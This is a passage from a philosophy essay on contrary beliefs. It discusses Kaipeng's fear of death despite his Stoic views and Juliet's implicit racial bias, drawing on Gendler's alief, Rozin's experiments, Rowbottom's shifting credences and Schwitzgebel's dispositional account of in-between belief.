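Her most interesting reason comes from the action account. Beliefs are supposed to guide us towards our goals, and she thought a belief in something impossible couldn't do this. In the strongest version Richard can give of her argument, a person who really believed an impossibility would behave at least as oddly as someone with Cotard delusion, who says she is dead. But Kripke's Pierre, who affirms that "Londres" is pretty and that London is not, behaves normally. So, on this argument, Pierre doesn't believe that London is both pretty and not pretty.

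Richard answers with a version of Aesop's fable of the dog and its reflection. When his dog is carrying one piece of meat and sees another, it drops the first, fetches the second, puts it on top of the first and picks up both. One day, crossing a stream on a plank, it sees its meat reflected in the water and drops the meat on the plank so that it can grab the "other" piece. It is planning to leave a piece of meat in one place, pick up the same piece somewhere else, and carry the two off together.

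The dog's plan is impossible, and the dog hasn't assented to any sentence. But its behaviour is easy to understand, because it doesn't realise that the meat it has tasted in its mouth is the same meat it has seen in the water. Pierre's behaviour makes sense in a similar way, because he thinks of London under two names. So sensible behaviour doesn't show that a person has no impossible beliefs, and Marcus's argument needs a further reason for denying that such behaviour reveals what it seems to reveal.

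Her principle also has an awkward consequence for Kaipeng. Many philosophers think that basic truths about value could not have been otherwise. If this applies to whether death is bad, then one of the claims "death is bad" and "death is not bad" is impossible, and Kaipeng can't believe it. We would then have to find out whether the Stoics were right about death before we could say what he believed.

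Olsson thinks that Marcus's principle leaves the puzzle largely in place, since it is almost as strange that a perfectly rational Pierre has two beliefs that can't both be true. He suggests a stronger principle, that there must be some possible situation in which everything a person believes is true. This would establish claim 5, because no possible situation makes both a proposition and its negation true. But it would also rule out authors like the one who believes each of the 300 statements in her book and also believes that at least one of them is false, because those beliefs can't all be true. There seem to be plenty of authors like her.

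### Belief about a proposition and belief about the world

We can also avoid the contradiction by holding that "believes" means one thing in claim 3 and another in claim 4. Fred Sommers (2009), in *Dissonant Beliefs*, distinguishes beliefs about propositions, which he calls *de dicto*, from beliefs about the world, which he calls *de mundo*. A person who hears a smoke alarm begins by believing something about the ringing, and then takes the world to be "smoke-alarm-ish". She may then accept the proposition that a smoke alarm is ringing, but she need not, and an animal without language would stop before that step.

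Sommers uses "the world" to mean what is and is not there. Our world is elk-ish but not elf-ish, since it contains elks and no elves. Usually only part of it is relevant, as when someone says that it is raining and means that it is raining here.

Sommers thinks the two kinds of belief often differ. A woman who doesn't believe in an afterlife may still feel that her dead father is checking on her. She accepts the proposition that he is gone, but she takes the world to be one with her father in it. People can also accept a proposition without a matching belief about the world. Educated people accept that E=mc², though many have no idea how the world would differ if it were false. Sommers thinks it is rational to keep the two kinds of belief aligned, but admits that this is hard when we learn so much difficult science.

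On this view, Kaipeng accepts the proposition that death is not bad but takes the world to be one in which death is a threat. Claim 3 then concerns beliefs in propositions, and claim 4 concerns beliefs about the world. Claim 5 applies only to beliefs of the same kind, so no contradiction follows.

Schwitzgebel objects that Sommers doesn't explain what someone whose affirmation and conduct diverge believes without qualification. He also thinks the distinction is too neat. Juliet accepts a proposition about equality, but she also recoils from blatant racism. Ben might take the correct road if the car in front of him turned off, and drive on towards the closed bridge if it didn't. Both tendencies concern how he takes the world to be. Kaipeng fits the distinction better than either, because nearly everything he does apart from judging and arguing is in line with the thought that death is bad.

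A more general worry is that we could escape any contradiction by giving a word two meanings. A man fishing from a riverbank can be at the bank and not at the bank without contradiction, because "bank" can mean the side of a river or a financial institution. But we need a reason beyond avoiding contradiction to think that "believe" is ambiguous, and the philosopher Paul Grice warned against multiplying senses "beyond necessity".

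Eric Marcus's *'Belief' and Belief* discusses a test proposed by other philosophers. If "believe" has two senses, we should be able to say that a person believes something in one sense but not in the other. Marcus imagines a defendant, Jana, who fired a gun at somebody and says she believed it was empty. The prosecutor asks why, if she merely believed this, she didn't check. She answers that she had no doubts and was wrong. So she believed it in the sense that applies to people who are mistaken without knowing it, but not in the sense that applies to people who know they are unsure. These senses don't help with Kaipeng, who has no doubts about the Stoics' conclusion. But they suggest that "believe" may be like "healthy", which applies to people and to food in different but related senses.

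### "I believe it, but it is false"

If Kaipeng believes that death is bad but judges that it isn't, he should be able to say so. Yet "death is not bad, but I believe that it is" sounds absurd, and Schwitzgebel remarks that nobody talks this way except under the influence of an unusual philosophical theory.

The remark resembles an example from the philosopher G. E. Moore, "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." This puzzled philosophers because it is absurd to say but could easily be true, since it often rains without a particular person believing it. Other people can say that it is raining and Moore doesn't believe it, and he can say afterwards that it was raining and he didn't believe it. The sentence is absurd only in the first person and the present tense. In Nick's and Kaipeng's remarks, the speaker ascribes a contrary belief to himself instead of denying that he has the right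 one, but the remarks are just as odd.

The usual explanation is that asserting something expresses the belief that it is true. Kaipeng expresses the belief that death is not bad in the first half of his sentence and ascribes the opposite belief to himself in the second. Antonia Peacocke, in *Knowing Yourself Is Something You Do*, offers a related explanation, that judging something to be true can itself be a way of ascribing the belief to oneself. On her account, Kaipeng has already ascribed to himself the belief that death is not bad by judging that it is not, and he then ascribes the opposite belief to himself.

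On either explanation, the oddity comes from asserting the two halves together and doesn't show that they can't both be true. Schwitzgebel accepts that this may be so, and that his own view also leads to some unnatural remarks. Still, the oddity counts against the view that affirming has nothing to do with believing, for the reason Hacker gave with his example about rain.

Some remarks of this form do make sense. Mark Crimmins imagines a woman who discovers that a man she knows to be very clever is also someone she has met in another guise and considers an idiot. She can sensibly tell him, "I falsely believe that you are an idiot." Her remark makes sense because, like Pierre, she has two ways of thinking of one thing. Kaipeng, however, thinks of the same thing in the same way when he trembles and when he reads the Stoics.

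Gertler thinks Nick can make such a remark even without two ways of thinking about salt. He would mean that he now judges, on the evidence, that spilling salt is harmless, but still has the standing belief that it brings bad luck. She says people in therapy often talk like this, as when a patient recognises that he still believes someone wronged him despite good evidence to the contrary. Other philosophers have called such a train of thought irrational. Gertler agrees that an ideally rational person would never have it, but she thinks a person may deserve credit for admitting it, since he can hardly correct the belief until he notices he has it.

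### Making up one's mind

"I suppose I still believe it" is easier to say than "I believe it, but it's false". "I suppose" and "still" suggest that the speaker is reporting something he has noticed about himself, as another person might. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) helps explain why reporting one's own belief this way is unusual.

Moran develops an observation of Gareth Evans's. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts about governments and armies as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call belief transparent because we look through the question about the belief to the question about the world. In a passage that Gertler quotes, Moran explains this by saying that, for a rational agent, being aware of a belief is being aware of a commitment to its truth. Telling people what you believe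 therefore usually means making up your mind, and Moran thinks that a person who could not do it this way would be estranged from herself.

When somebody asks Kaipeng whether he believes death is bad, he considers whether it is, remembers the Stoics' arguments and says no. He has no reason to ask separately what he is disposed to act on, because he thinks that in deciding what is true he is deciding what to rely on when he acts. So the two senses of "believe" seem the same to him.

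Unlike Kaipeng, a friend beside him on the battlefield can't find out what he believes by thinking about death. She has to consider what he says and does, and his words suggest one belief while his trembling suggests another. It makes sense for her to say that he believes what he says in one sense but not in the other.

Moran's account explains why Kaipeng doesn't notice the split when he answers the question, but not how he could find out about it. Gertler argues that considering the facts often produces a new judgement instead of revealing a belief that was already there. She compares it to finding out whether you are wiggling your toes by trying to wiggle them. You end up with a true belief about your toes, but you haven't learned what they were doing when you were asked.

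Gertler adapts a study by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft (1993), who asked people to reflect on why they felt as they did about their partners. People tended to give reasons that were plausible and easy to put into words but not always the real causes, and they then often changed their attitudes to fit those reasons. In Gertler's version, Lucy has long believed that she will marry Schroeder. When somebody asks about their future, she happens to be worrying about money, thinks of how little he is likely to earn, and says she doubts that they will ever marry. Her answer is a poor guide to what she believed a minute earlier, and giving it may change what she believes afterwards.

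Nick can better find out whether he still believes salt is dangerous by observing himself than by thinking about whether it is. He imagines spilling salt from a shaker, notices a feeling of foreboding and an urge to throw some over his shoulder, and concludes that he still has the belief. Gertler cites research suggesting that people can detect motives they are not conscious of by vividly imagining a situation and attending to how it makes them feel. Kaipeng could do the same by imagining that a doctor has just told him he has a month to live.

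Kaipeng might then say he supposes he still believes death is bad, and his friend would say the same about him. His friend can stop at that description, but Kaipeng also thinks the belief is false, which gives him a reason to try to get rid of it.

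## Explaining contrary conduct without a contrary belief

Kaipeng might ask whether he believes that death is bad before he tries to get rid of the belief. Perhaps he trembles because of something in his mind that isn't a belief, or perhaps he is less sure of the Stoics' conclusion on the battlefield than in his study. Either explanation lets us accept everything he says and does without ascribing to him the contradictory beliefs that death is bad and that it isn't.

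### Fear on a safe floor

In March 2007 a glass walkway opened at the Grand Canyon, where visitors look down through the floor at a drop of thousands of feet. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, thinks that the visitors who walk to the middle believe the walkway will hold, because nobody would willingly step onto it with the slightest doubt, and yet many of them are dizzy and afraid. In the published version (2008), she notes that Hume and Pascal discussed much the same case. Hume's example was a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage, who can't help trembling although he knows that he is perfectly safe.

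Gendler says that these people *alieve* something that conflicts with what they believe. A typical alief has three parts: a representation of something, a feeling, and a readiness to act. On the walkway, these are the appearance of a cliff edge, fear, and a readying of the muscles to retreat. Association links the parts, so they tend to occur together. The visitor need not be aware of any of this or actually step back. She can also have the alief in a standing form, even at home in bed, if the sight of a sheer drop would set off this combination. Gendler's *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008) defines an alief more briefly as, roughly, an inborn or habitual tendency to react in a certain way to what seems to be there.

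Aliefs often agree with beliefs, and when they do, we don't notice them. Someone who steps onto a wooden porch has aliefs about it, but they prompt the same movements as her belief that it will bear her weight. A conflict between the two can even be useful. Someone who sets her watch five minutes fast and sees that it shows 9.45 believes that it is 9.40, but she feels rushed and hurries.

More familiar explanations don't fit the frightened visitors. They aren't trying to fool anyone, and they aren't deceiving themselves, since they readily say that the floor is safe. They also aren't worried about a small risk. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may be relieved when the day stays dry, but a man who shrinks back from a film monster isn't relieved afterwards that it stayed on the screen. Gendler uses a mistake of her own to show that forgetting need not be the explanation either. She had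 flown to a meeting without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While explaining that she needed so much because she didn't have her wallet, she rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the money in. Ben, by contrast, isn't thinking about the closed bridge at all when he reaches his junction.

Price had already described milder cases, which he called half-beliefs. A man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder will walk under it without a qualm if he is about to miss his train. Gendler accepts this about ladders but thinks fear of heights is more stubborn. If her child were in danger on the far side of a glass bridge, she would cross it, completely certain that it was safe, but she would still shudder.

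### Fudge, sugar and a murderer's sweater

Gendler also relies on the work of the psychologist Paul Rozin, who studied what anthropologists call sympathetic magic, the idea that things keep a trace of whatever has touched them and that a likeness of a thing shares its powers. In 1986 Rozin, Linda Millman and Carol Nemeroff reported, in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, a great deal of evidence of such thinking in all 50 of their subjects. In one test, subjects ate a piece of good chocolate fudge and were then offered two more pieces, one shaped like a disc and the other like a realistic dog turd. They knew that both had the same ingredients but were strikingly reluctant to eat the turd-shaped one. They also threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked.

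In another experiment, subjects watched someone pour sugar from a commercial packet into two clean bottles. They labelled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide", choosing for themselves which bottle got which label. Most were more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle labelled cyanide, though they knew this was foolish. In *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* (1990), Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Bonnie Ross described a variation in which the alarming label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a red skull and crossbones with the word "not" in front of it. The experimenter stirred half a spoonful from each bottle into its own cup of fruit drink. The reluctance was weaker but did not disappear.

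For Gendler, the variation counts against explaining the reluctance by imagination. Someone who avoids a bottle labelled as cyanide might be imagining that it contains cyanide. But the second label would prompt her, if anything, to imagine a bottle with no cyanide in it. The word "cyanide" seems to put people off whatever the rest of the label says. Gendler adds that two phrases can set off quite different aliefs even in someone who has in mind that they mean the same thing. A label reading "safe to consume" would presumably not have troubled anyone.

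Gendler claims that if we asked such people to bet, they would bet on what they affirm. Some later results support her. In *Head versus heart*, Rozin, Grant and colleagues (2007) asked 152 people waiting for jury service in Philadelphia about a new sweater that a convicted murderer had worn for a day and that had then been thoroughly washed. Of the 46 who rated how pleasant it would be to wear the sweater alone in their room for three hours, 83 per cent rated it below an identical sweater that the murderer hadn't worn. Of the 53 who chose between the two sweaters, 87 per cent preferred the other one. But of the 53 who said how much they would pay not to wear the murderer's sweater, only 34 per cent would pay anything.

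The researchers also had answers from 32 students on two occasions, two months apart, once as a rating and once as a sum of money. Each student judged two sweaters, the murderer's and one with "convicted murderer" on its label, which makes 64 comparisons. In 19 of these, the student treated the sweater as worse when rating it but not when giving a sum of money, and in one the reverse happened.

All these answers were about imaginary choices, so they don't show what people would do with real money. Being willing to pay also doesn't show that someone believes the sweater is harmful, because it can be sensible to pay a little to avoid three hours of mild disgust.

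It is hard to tell from conduct alone whether someone has a belief or an alief. Cognition and Culture's *Do people ever engage in "magical thinking"?* compares people who avoid a glass and say this is silly with people who avoid it and say there is bad magic in it. Both groups behave the same way, which suggests that what they say is an interpretation of their behaviour and not its cause.

However, Gendler's definition suggests another way to tell the difference. A belief leads to action only in combination with a desire, whereas an alief readies a response directly. So we can ask what a person would do if she wanted something else. If one of Rozin's subjects wanted to poison a rat, she would presumably not use the sugar she had labelled as cyanide, although she would if she believed it was cyanide. Gertler's Nick does use the supposed danger when he spills salt on purpose in a self-destructive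 mood, so his superstition looks more like a belief than the fear on the walkway does.

Kaipeng's trembling is probably an alief by this test. The steps he takes to put off his death are harder to classify, because they are means to an end. He may have to choose a safer road or consult a doctor, and a readiness to flinch doesn't explain such planning. Gendler could say that Kaipeng wants to live, as a smoker may want a cigarette that he doesn't think is worth having. This would explain the planning without a belief that death is bad, but alief would then explain only part of his conduct.

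### Evidence and habit

Gendler separates alief from belief mainly because beliefs, which are meant to track the truth, change in response to evidence, while aliefs change in response to habit. If a woman believes that a floor is unsafe and learns that it is safe, she will stop believing that it is unsafe, but she may go on alieving it. Gendler also distinguishes alief from imagination. Nobody would criticise the woman for *imagining* that the floor was unsafe, but there is something amiss when she keeps recoiling from a floor she knows to be safe. We can also imagine almost anything we like, but we can't choose our aliefs, because they depend on associations produced by our own experience and that of our ancestors. We can at most cultivate them, as someone does who deliberately gets used to heights. She can do this fully aware of what she is doing, while someone who tricks herself into a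 belief has to lose sight of the trick.

Aaron Zimmerman reaches a similar conclusion from the ways we praise and criticise people for what they believe. In his example, as Schwitzgebel reports it, someone absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to the place where the bin used to be. It would be wrong to belittle him as ignorant or to try to persuade him with arguments that the bin has moved. Both responses would be appropriate if he believed the bin was still there, so he doesn't believe it.

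Schwitzgebel agrees about ignorance and argument but thinks other criticisms fit. Ben can blame himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open. Kaipeng's fellow Stoics can scorn his wavering attitude to death, and a well-timed argument might even interrupt one of Juliet's biased reactions. We can praise her for assessing the research well, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions. These examples are convincing for Juliet and Kaipeng but less so for Ben, since "how stupid of me, I thought it was open" may just mean that he wasn't thinking about the bridge.

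In *The Revisability View of Belief*, the philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if the person could, given the way her mind works, rationally revise it in response to any strong enough conflicting evidence available to her. Her two main premises are that people ought to revise their beliefs when strong evidence goes against them, and that nobody is rationally required to do what she can't do. We don't think, for example, that someone who reads no Mandarin ought to have noticed that a Mandarin text contradicts its English translation. So, on these premises, people must be able to revise each of their beliefs when strong evidence goes against it.

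An apparent counterexample to the second premise is a woman who trusts a friend completely and can't bring herself to think that the friend robbed her, although the police have conclusive evidence. She ought to change her mind, but she can't do it at will. Helton replies that the ability to revise a belief need not be voluntary. If the woman would accept the evidence once her affection had faded, she has this ability, and her affection only masks it.

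Helton's condition allows for a good deal of stubbornness. She cites a study by Christina Schwind and colleagues (2012) of opinions about healthy people using drugs to improve their performance. Participants who could choose one of eight arguments to read tended to pick one that supported what they already thought, and their views hardly changed. But participants moderated their views when the researchers encouraged them to read an argument for the other side. So an opinion may persist mainly because the person avoids evidence against it.

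The condition also has a consequence that is hard to accept. Helton imagines a woman who learns that the farmers' market is on Fridays and then suffers a small brain lesion that leaves her unable to revise this view. Although she reads on flyers and hears repeatedly from friends that the market has moved to Sundays, she still turns up every Friday and tells anyone who asks that the market is on Fridays. She believes this on both the affirmation account and the action account, but Helton says that she doesn't. Helton points out that people can also act and reason on a pretence or a supposition, so her behaviour doesn't prove that she has a belief. But people who are pretending or supposing usually know it, while this woman is baffled to find an empty square. It is at least as plausible that she has a belief she can't revise, and that we shouldn't blame her for it.

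Helton's condition also does not rule out that Juliet's bias is a belief. Helton uses "belief" broadly enough to include an unnoticed impression, picked up from commercials, that fruit juice is healthy. If years of encountering brilliant black students could eventually change Juliet's expectations in the right way, those expectations meet the condition.

### Do automatic reactions ignore evidence?

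Schwitzgebel thinks Gendler exaggerates the contrast between evidence and habit. When he starts using a new car park, the direction in which he sets off from his office changes, sometimes at once and without further thought. When someone learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love", her spontaneous reaction to it changes too. But considered opinions can be slow to respond to evidence. Schwitzgebel suspects that Juliet's judgement about race is tied up with her liberal values, and that many liberals would be slow to give it up if good evidence against it emerged.

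The most common measure of automatic reactions to race is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can by pressing two keys. Some people are quicker when black faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words. Psychologists usually take this as a sign of implicit prejudice. Schwitzgebel cites Ashby Plant and colleagues (2009), who reported that implicit prejudice declined dramatically with extended exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. But Kathleen Schmidt and Brian Nosek (2010) studied a much larger group, who took the test on a public website, and found that attitudes barely changed during the campaign and the early months of Obama's presidency.

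The larger study is the better guide to what happened, but neither result would settle whether implicit prejudice responds to evidence. If prejudice had fallen, Gendler could say that months of seeing a black man among cheering crowds had built up new associations. Even if prejudice does respond to evidence, it might not have changed, because one brilliant politician is poor evidence about the average intelligence of tens of millions of people, and even a convinced racist could admit exceptions.

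Juliet's own classes provide much better evidence. She notices her black students' insightful comments because they surprise her. An ordinary belief that these students were less able would have weakened over the years. The persistence of her bias therefore favours Gendler, although Schwitzgebel would expect it to give way eventually if she met enough brilliant black people.

Evidence and habit are also hard to separate in the case of the walkway. Gendler allows that people can get used to such things, and says they do so by forming new associations. But every safe crossing is also a small piece of evidence that the floor will hold. To separate the two, we could have a nervous visitor cross a simulated walkway a hundred times, which would give her practice but no evidence about the strength of the real one. If she was then as calm on the real walkway as somebody who had crossed it a hundred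 times, that would suggest that practice, and not evidence, had reduced her fear.

### What is the content of an alief?

Eric Mandelbaum objects to alief on different grounds. He argues that if aliefs have propositional content, it is unclear how they differ from states we already recognise, such as beliefs that a person hasn't noticed, and that if they lack it, they can't explain what Gendler wants them to explain.

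The darts show the second half of the dilemma most clearly. Gendler describes the thrower's alief as being about a harmful action directed at someone she loves. But a mere association between the ideas of a loved one, a dart and harm leaves out who is harming whom, just as the ideas of a dog, a man and biting don't specify which bit the other.

Gendler says that she uses "content" loosely, and that an alief's content need not be a proposition. The experiment with the "not poison" label supports her, since the subjects seem to have reacted to the words and not to the proposition they expressed. Juliet's bias is a harder case, because she expects less wit from a particular cashier and wants more proof that a particular applicant is intelligent, and these expectations can be wrong, as beliefs can. Thompson reports Mandelbaum's related point that if aliefs aren't propositional, they are neither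 true nor false, so Gendler needs some other explanation of what makes Juliet's alief racist.

Thompson doubts that we need a new kind of state. Philosophers already distinguish explicit beliefs, which people can report immediately, from implicit ones, which guide what they do and which they could bring to mind if they had reason to. He doesn't think a conflict between a professed judgement and an implicit belief is mysterious enough to need a further category. If it were, he argues, we would have equally good reason to add many more. This is simpler than Gendler's theory, but it ascribes contrary beliefs to Juliet, which alief was supposed to avoid.

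Neil Levy's view lies between these two. He thinks that implicit attitudes have propositional content, and that they sometimes respond to evidence and lead to inferences as beliefs do, but not widely or reliably enough to be beliefs. He calls them "patchy endorsements". Juliet's bias fits this description well. It leads her to conclusions about a particular essay, but concluding that the essay is excellent does little to change the bias. Albahari also accepts that alief is a real category but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims. The walkway visitor's fear is a good candidate for an alief, and Juliet's bias is a much weaker one.

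### Confidence that changes with circumstances

Gendler assumes that the visitor is as sure the floor is safe while crossing it as she was in the car park. But a person's confidence in what she affirms may fall just when her conduct seems to conflict with it. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, describes two ways this could happen.

The first explanation is a change of information. How confident a person is of one thing depends on what else she takes to be true, and this changes all the time. Jack isn't contradicting himself if he tells his wife, Jill, that he expects no rain on his hike, then packs waterproofs the next morning because he has just seen a new forecast. The change is harder to notice when somebody only just believes what she says. A priest in a crisis of doubt may sincerely assert that God exists, then hear of a natural disaster and no longer be confident enough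 to count as a believer. The way he acts afterwards will puzzle us unless we know how close he was to losing his belief.

Kaipeng's information changes on the battlefield too. Rowbottom imagines that Kaipeng has a credence of 0.9 that death is bad, given that his own death is imminent, and 0.1 otherwise. If Kaipeng thinks in his study that he has a 1 per cent chance of being about to die, and his credences follow the laws of probability, his credence that death is bad is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11. So he can sincerely affirm that death is not bad. On the battlefield he becomes certain that death is imminent, his credence jumps to 0.9, and he trembles. Rowbottom grants that an ideally rational person wouldn't have credences like these, since the closeness of a death is no evidence that it is bad.

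The second way is a change of mood or emotion. Kaipeng may learn nothing relevant on the battlefield, but the noise, smoke and stench frighten him, and his fear raises his credence that death is bad. Rowbottom thinks this explanation may seem contrived for Kaipeng but fits Antonio, a character in an example of Schwitzgebel's. Antonio is certain of God's involvement when a child is born, but finds the idea foolish when the church gossips have invaded his house. His evidence is the same both times, but he feels wonder at the birth and irritation at the gossips.

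The two kinds of change can also combine. Rowbottom's Marcus tells his flatmate that he is going to kiss a woman he has met online. On the date, she doesn't look as he expected and he is nervous, so he becomes much less confident that he will kiss her. Back at home with her photographs, he calms down, grows confident again and arranges another date, which will go no better.

Schwitzgebel's main objection is that this approach doesn't describe Juliet's general attitude, such as what she believes about race while she is mowing the lawn. Rowbottom replies that her confidence may stay the same while she mows the lawn, washes the dishes or sleeps, and change only when she meets or imagines somebody who isn't white. He adds that whenever we ascribe a belief to someone, we have a limited range of circumstances in mind. Someone who says that Jack expects a dry day doesn't mean that Jack would still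 expect one whatever the forecast.

The other objection is that Juliet can affirm equality and act against it at the same time, as she does when she undervalues an essay whose egalitarian conclusion she accepts. One of Rowbottom's two answers is that people can be wrong about how confident they are. He follows Ramsey, who thought that we often judge the strength of our beliefs by guessing how we would act, and most of us guess too favourably. So as Juliet reads the essay, she may take herself to think its conclusion is true when her confidence in it has dropped. But if so, she sincerely affirms something without believing it, and Rowbottom can no longer say that affirming a proposition is enough for believing it.

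His other answer is that her confidence may go up and down too fast for anyone to notice. He points out that physicists can't measure speed at an instant either, so they calculate it from the distance covered over a short time. This answer preserves the link between affirming and believing, but it is hard to test. If rapid changes and a steady conflict look the same to Juliet and to everybody watching her, we have no more reason to accept one than the other. Rowbottom claims only that changes in confidence reasonably explain some cases, and he thinks rival explanations may be right about others.

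We could often decide between shifting confidence and alief by questioning the person while she is reacting. If a visitor in the middle of the glass floor has become less sure that it is safe, she should demand better odds to bet on its safety than she would have demanded in the car park. Gendler expects her to demand the same odds, even with her knees shaking. Similarly, a colleague could look in while Juliet was grading and ask whether she thought the races were equally intelligent. If she said yes as firmly as ever, and then gave the essay a lower mark than it deserved, it would be hard to explain the mark by a loss of confidence.

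Rowbottom suggests that when we ask in general what someone like Antonio believes, we usually want to know how confident he is when he is calm. Likewise, Rowbottom doesn't take the self-esteem of friends with bipolar disorder during a depressive or elated period to be their usual opinion of themselves. This seems right for moods that come and go. But Juliet is calm when she grades essays, and she grades them every term. If we describe her general attitude by how confident she is of racial equality while mowing the lawn, we will say that she believes in it, and a black student deciding whether to take her class will have learned nothing about how she grades.

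## Treating the conflicted person as partly believing

The student would learn more from someone who told her both how Juliet argues and how Juliet grades. Schwitzgebel thinks a full description of this kind also answers the question of what Juliet believes. On his theory, a person believes a proposition if she matches, closely enough and in the respects that matter, the profile of dispositions we associate with believing it. Juliet matches the profile for racial equality in some respects but not others, so she is somewhere between believing in it and not believing in it.

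### Juliet's profile

Schwitzgebel divides the dispositions in a profile into dispositions to behave in certain ways, to have certain experiences, and to draw conclusions or acquire desires and habits that fit the belief. A disposition can also belong to more than one kind. For example, a woman who believes that there is beer in her fridge is disposed to search it anxiously when the beer seems to have run out.

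We can recognise a believer without listing the whole profile, which nobody could do. For example, we have never thought about how a person would behave if she believed that Ed's bowling ball was full of custard, but we would expect her to be surprised if it knocked down all the pins.

The table shows part of the profile for beer next to a comparable profile for the belief that the races are equally intelligent. The last column is based on Schwitzgebel's description of Juliet.

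| Kind | There is beer in the fridge | The races are equally intelligent | Does Juliet match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Says so when the subject comes up | Says so when the subject comes up | Yes |
| Behaviour | Goes to the fridge for a beer | Gives equal marks for equal work | No |
| Behaviour | Offers a beer to a thirsty guest | Wants the same evidence of intelligence from every job applicant | No |
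| Experience | Silently affirms that there is beer | Silently affirms that the races are equal | Yes |
| Experience | Is surprised to find no beer | Is no more surprised by a black student's insight than by a white student's | No |
| Inference | Concludes that there is beer in the house | Concludes that a theory of white superiority is false | Yes |
| Inference | Plans the evening on the assumption that there is beer | Interprets students' comments without assuming less of black students | Only with effort |

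Juliet matches three items in the profile, fails to match three, and matches one with effort. These totals mean little because they depend on how we divide the items. If we counted essays, exams and presentations separately, her one failure over grading would become three. Schwitzgebel says that the proportion of the dispositions a person has matters, but so does how central each one is to the profile. He adds that how central a disposition is depends on why we are asking. The three items Juliet matches are central for someone organising a debate, while grades and expectations are central for a black student choosing a class.

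In another of his examples, a child revising for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, we can say that she believes what she read. If we want to know whether she thinks Europeans landed there in 1620, we shouldn't say so. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, and only our reason for describing it has changed.

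### Vague, as "tall" is vague

A man of 178 centimetres may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Once we have measured him, we have nothing more to find out about whether he is tall, and we can only decide how to describe him. Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of Juliet. If we knew all her dispositions, it would be a mistake to keep asking what she really believes.

We can't always rank believers on a single scale, as we rank people by height, because two people can each match half of a profile and have no items in common. Courage is a closer comparison. Schwitzgebel asks whether a person is courageous if she is very courageous in some ways and cowardly in others, and the best answer is to say in which ways she is courageous and in which she is cowardly.

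A single number for confidence can't describe most in-between cases of belief. In an example from Schwitzgebel, Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. When he comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid, accuses him and doesn't believe his denials. If her confidence that he smokes is 0.05 at lunch and 0.95 late at night, the average is 0.5. But a person with a steady confidence of 0.5 would be unsure on both occasions, while Geraldine is confident at lunch that he doesn't smoke and confident at night that he does.

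Rowbottom would use two numbers and say that Geraldine's confidence shifts between them, but neither seems right while she is at work and not thinking about Adam. Forgetting is also hard to describe with a number. When Schwitzgebel was losing his memory of an old telephone number, he could be completely unsure of it until a prompt made him very confident. His theory does include low confidence as one kind of partial match. A man who is only fairly sure that he has beer tells his guest "let me check" and isn't much surprised to find none. But unlike Geraldine, he hesitates whenever the subject comes up.

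The theory also avoids the contradiction about Kaipeng, since a partial match never makes it true both that he believes death is not bad and that he doesn't. Calling him "in between believing and not believing" raises the same puzzle as calling the man of 178 centimetres neither tall nor not tall. If it isn't true that Kaipeng believes something, it seems to follow that he doesn't believe it. But when we say that the man is neither tall nor not tall, we mean that neither description is accurate without qualification. Philosophers disagree about the logic of such words, but they accept that some men are of medium height.

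### Price's half-beliefs

Price described a state much like this in the Gifford Lecture *Half-Belief*. His most important example is a man who half-believes in God. In church on Sundays he inwardly assents to what he hears, and feels reverence and contrition. During the week he seldom prays and hardly ever forgives anyone who has wronged him. Price denies that the man is a hypocrite, because his assent on Sundays is real and may even be strong.

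Price distinguishes half-belief from mild belief. Someone who is fairly confident that a letter will come tomorrow stays fairly confident all day unless he gets new evidence, such as news that his correspondent has influenza. A half-believer's attitude changes although his evidence stays the same. Half-believing also differs from believing half of something, as a Christian Communist does when he accepts Marx's economics but rejects Marx's atheism.

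People drop half-beliefs when circumstances change. A man at the theatre may weep for the heroine, but he doesn't call the police when the villain catches her. A child who has been playing bears becomes frightened in a dark passage, then forgets the bear when somebody tells him the Christmas presents are being opened downstairs.

The Sunday believer is easy to describe as a partial match to a profile. Juliet, however, is not a half-believer of Price's kind, because her sincere view and her bias can show at the same moment, and because her bias persists when the stakes rise, affecting her even when she needs to hire a good office manager. Price also suggests that a half-believer has a somewhat divided personality, believing with one part of his mind and not with another. Schwitzgebel's theory lets us describe the mixture without dividing the person into parts.

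Price adds that half-belief can be a good thing, because people who change their whole outlook often have to pass through a stage of half-believing the new one. Juliet could be at such a stage if her expectations are slowly catching up with her arguments. She would then come to believe fully in equality by acquiring the missing dispositions one after another, and her belief need not have begun on any particular day.

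### Thinking too well of ourselves

Schwitzgebel considers Juliet's case open, meaning that the facts permit more than one reasonable classification, so he gives practical reasons for choosing his. His main example is Daniel, a left-leaning graduate student in philosophy. Daniel says passionately that people in badly paid jobs deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors. He tips generously and tries to be especially nice to such people, but his kindness seems forced. He corners a man clearing tables in a diner to tell him that his work is just as valuable as writing philosophy. Without thinking about it, he steps aside in the corridor for people who look successful. If he saw a labourer with plenty of legroom on a plane and an engineer squeezed into a middle seat, he might briefly think something was wrong.

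If sincere judgement were enough for belief, Daniel could find out whether he believes in equal respect just by asking himself whether everybody deserves it. He would say yes and feel pleased with himself. Schwitzgebel calls such opinions of oneself "noxiously comfortable". If believing also requires living accordingly, Daniel also has to consider whom he listens to and whose approval he wants, which is harder and less pleasant.

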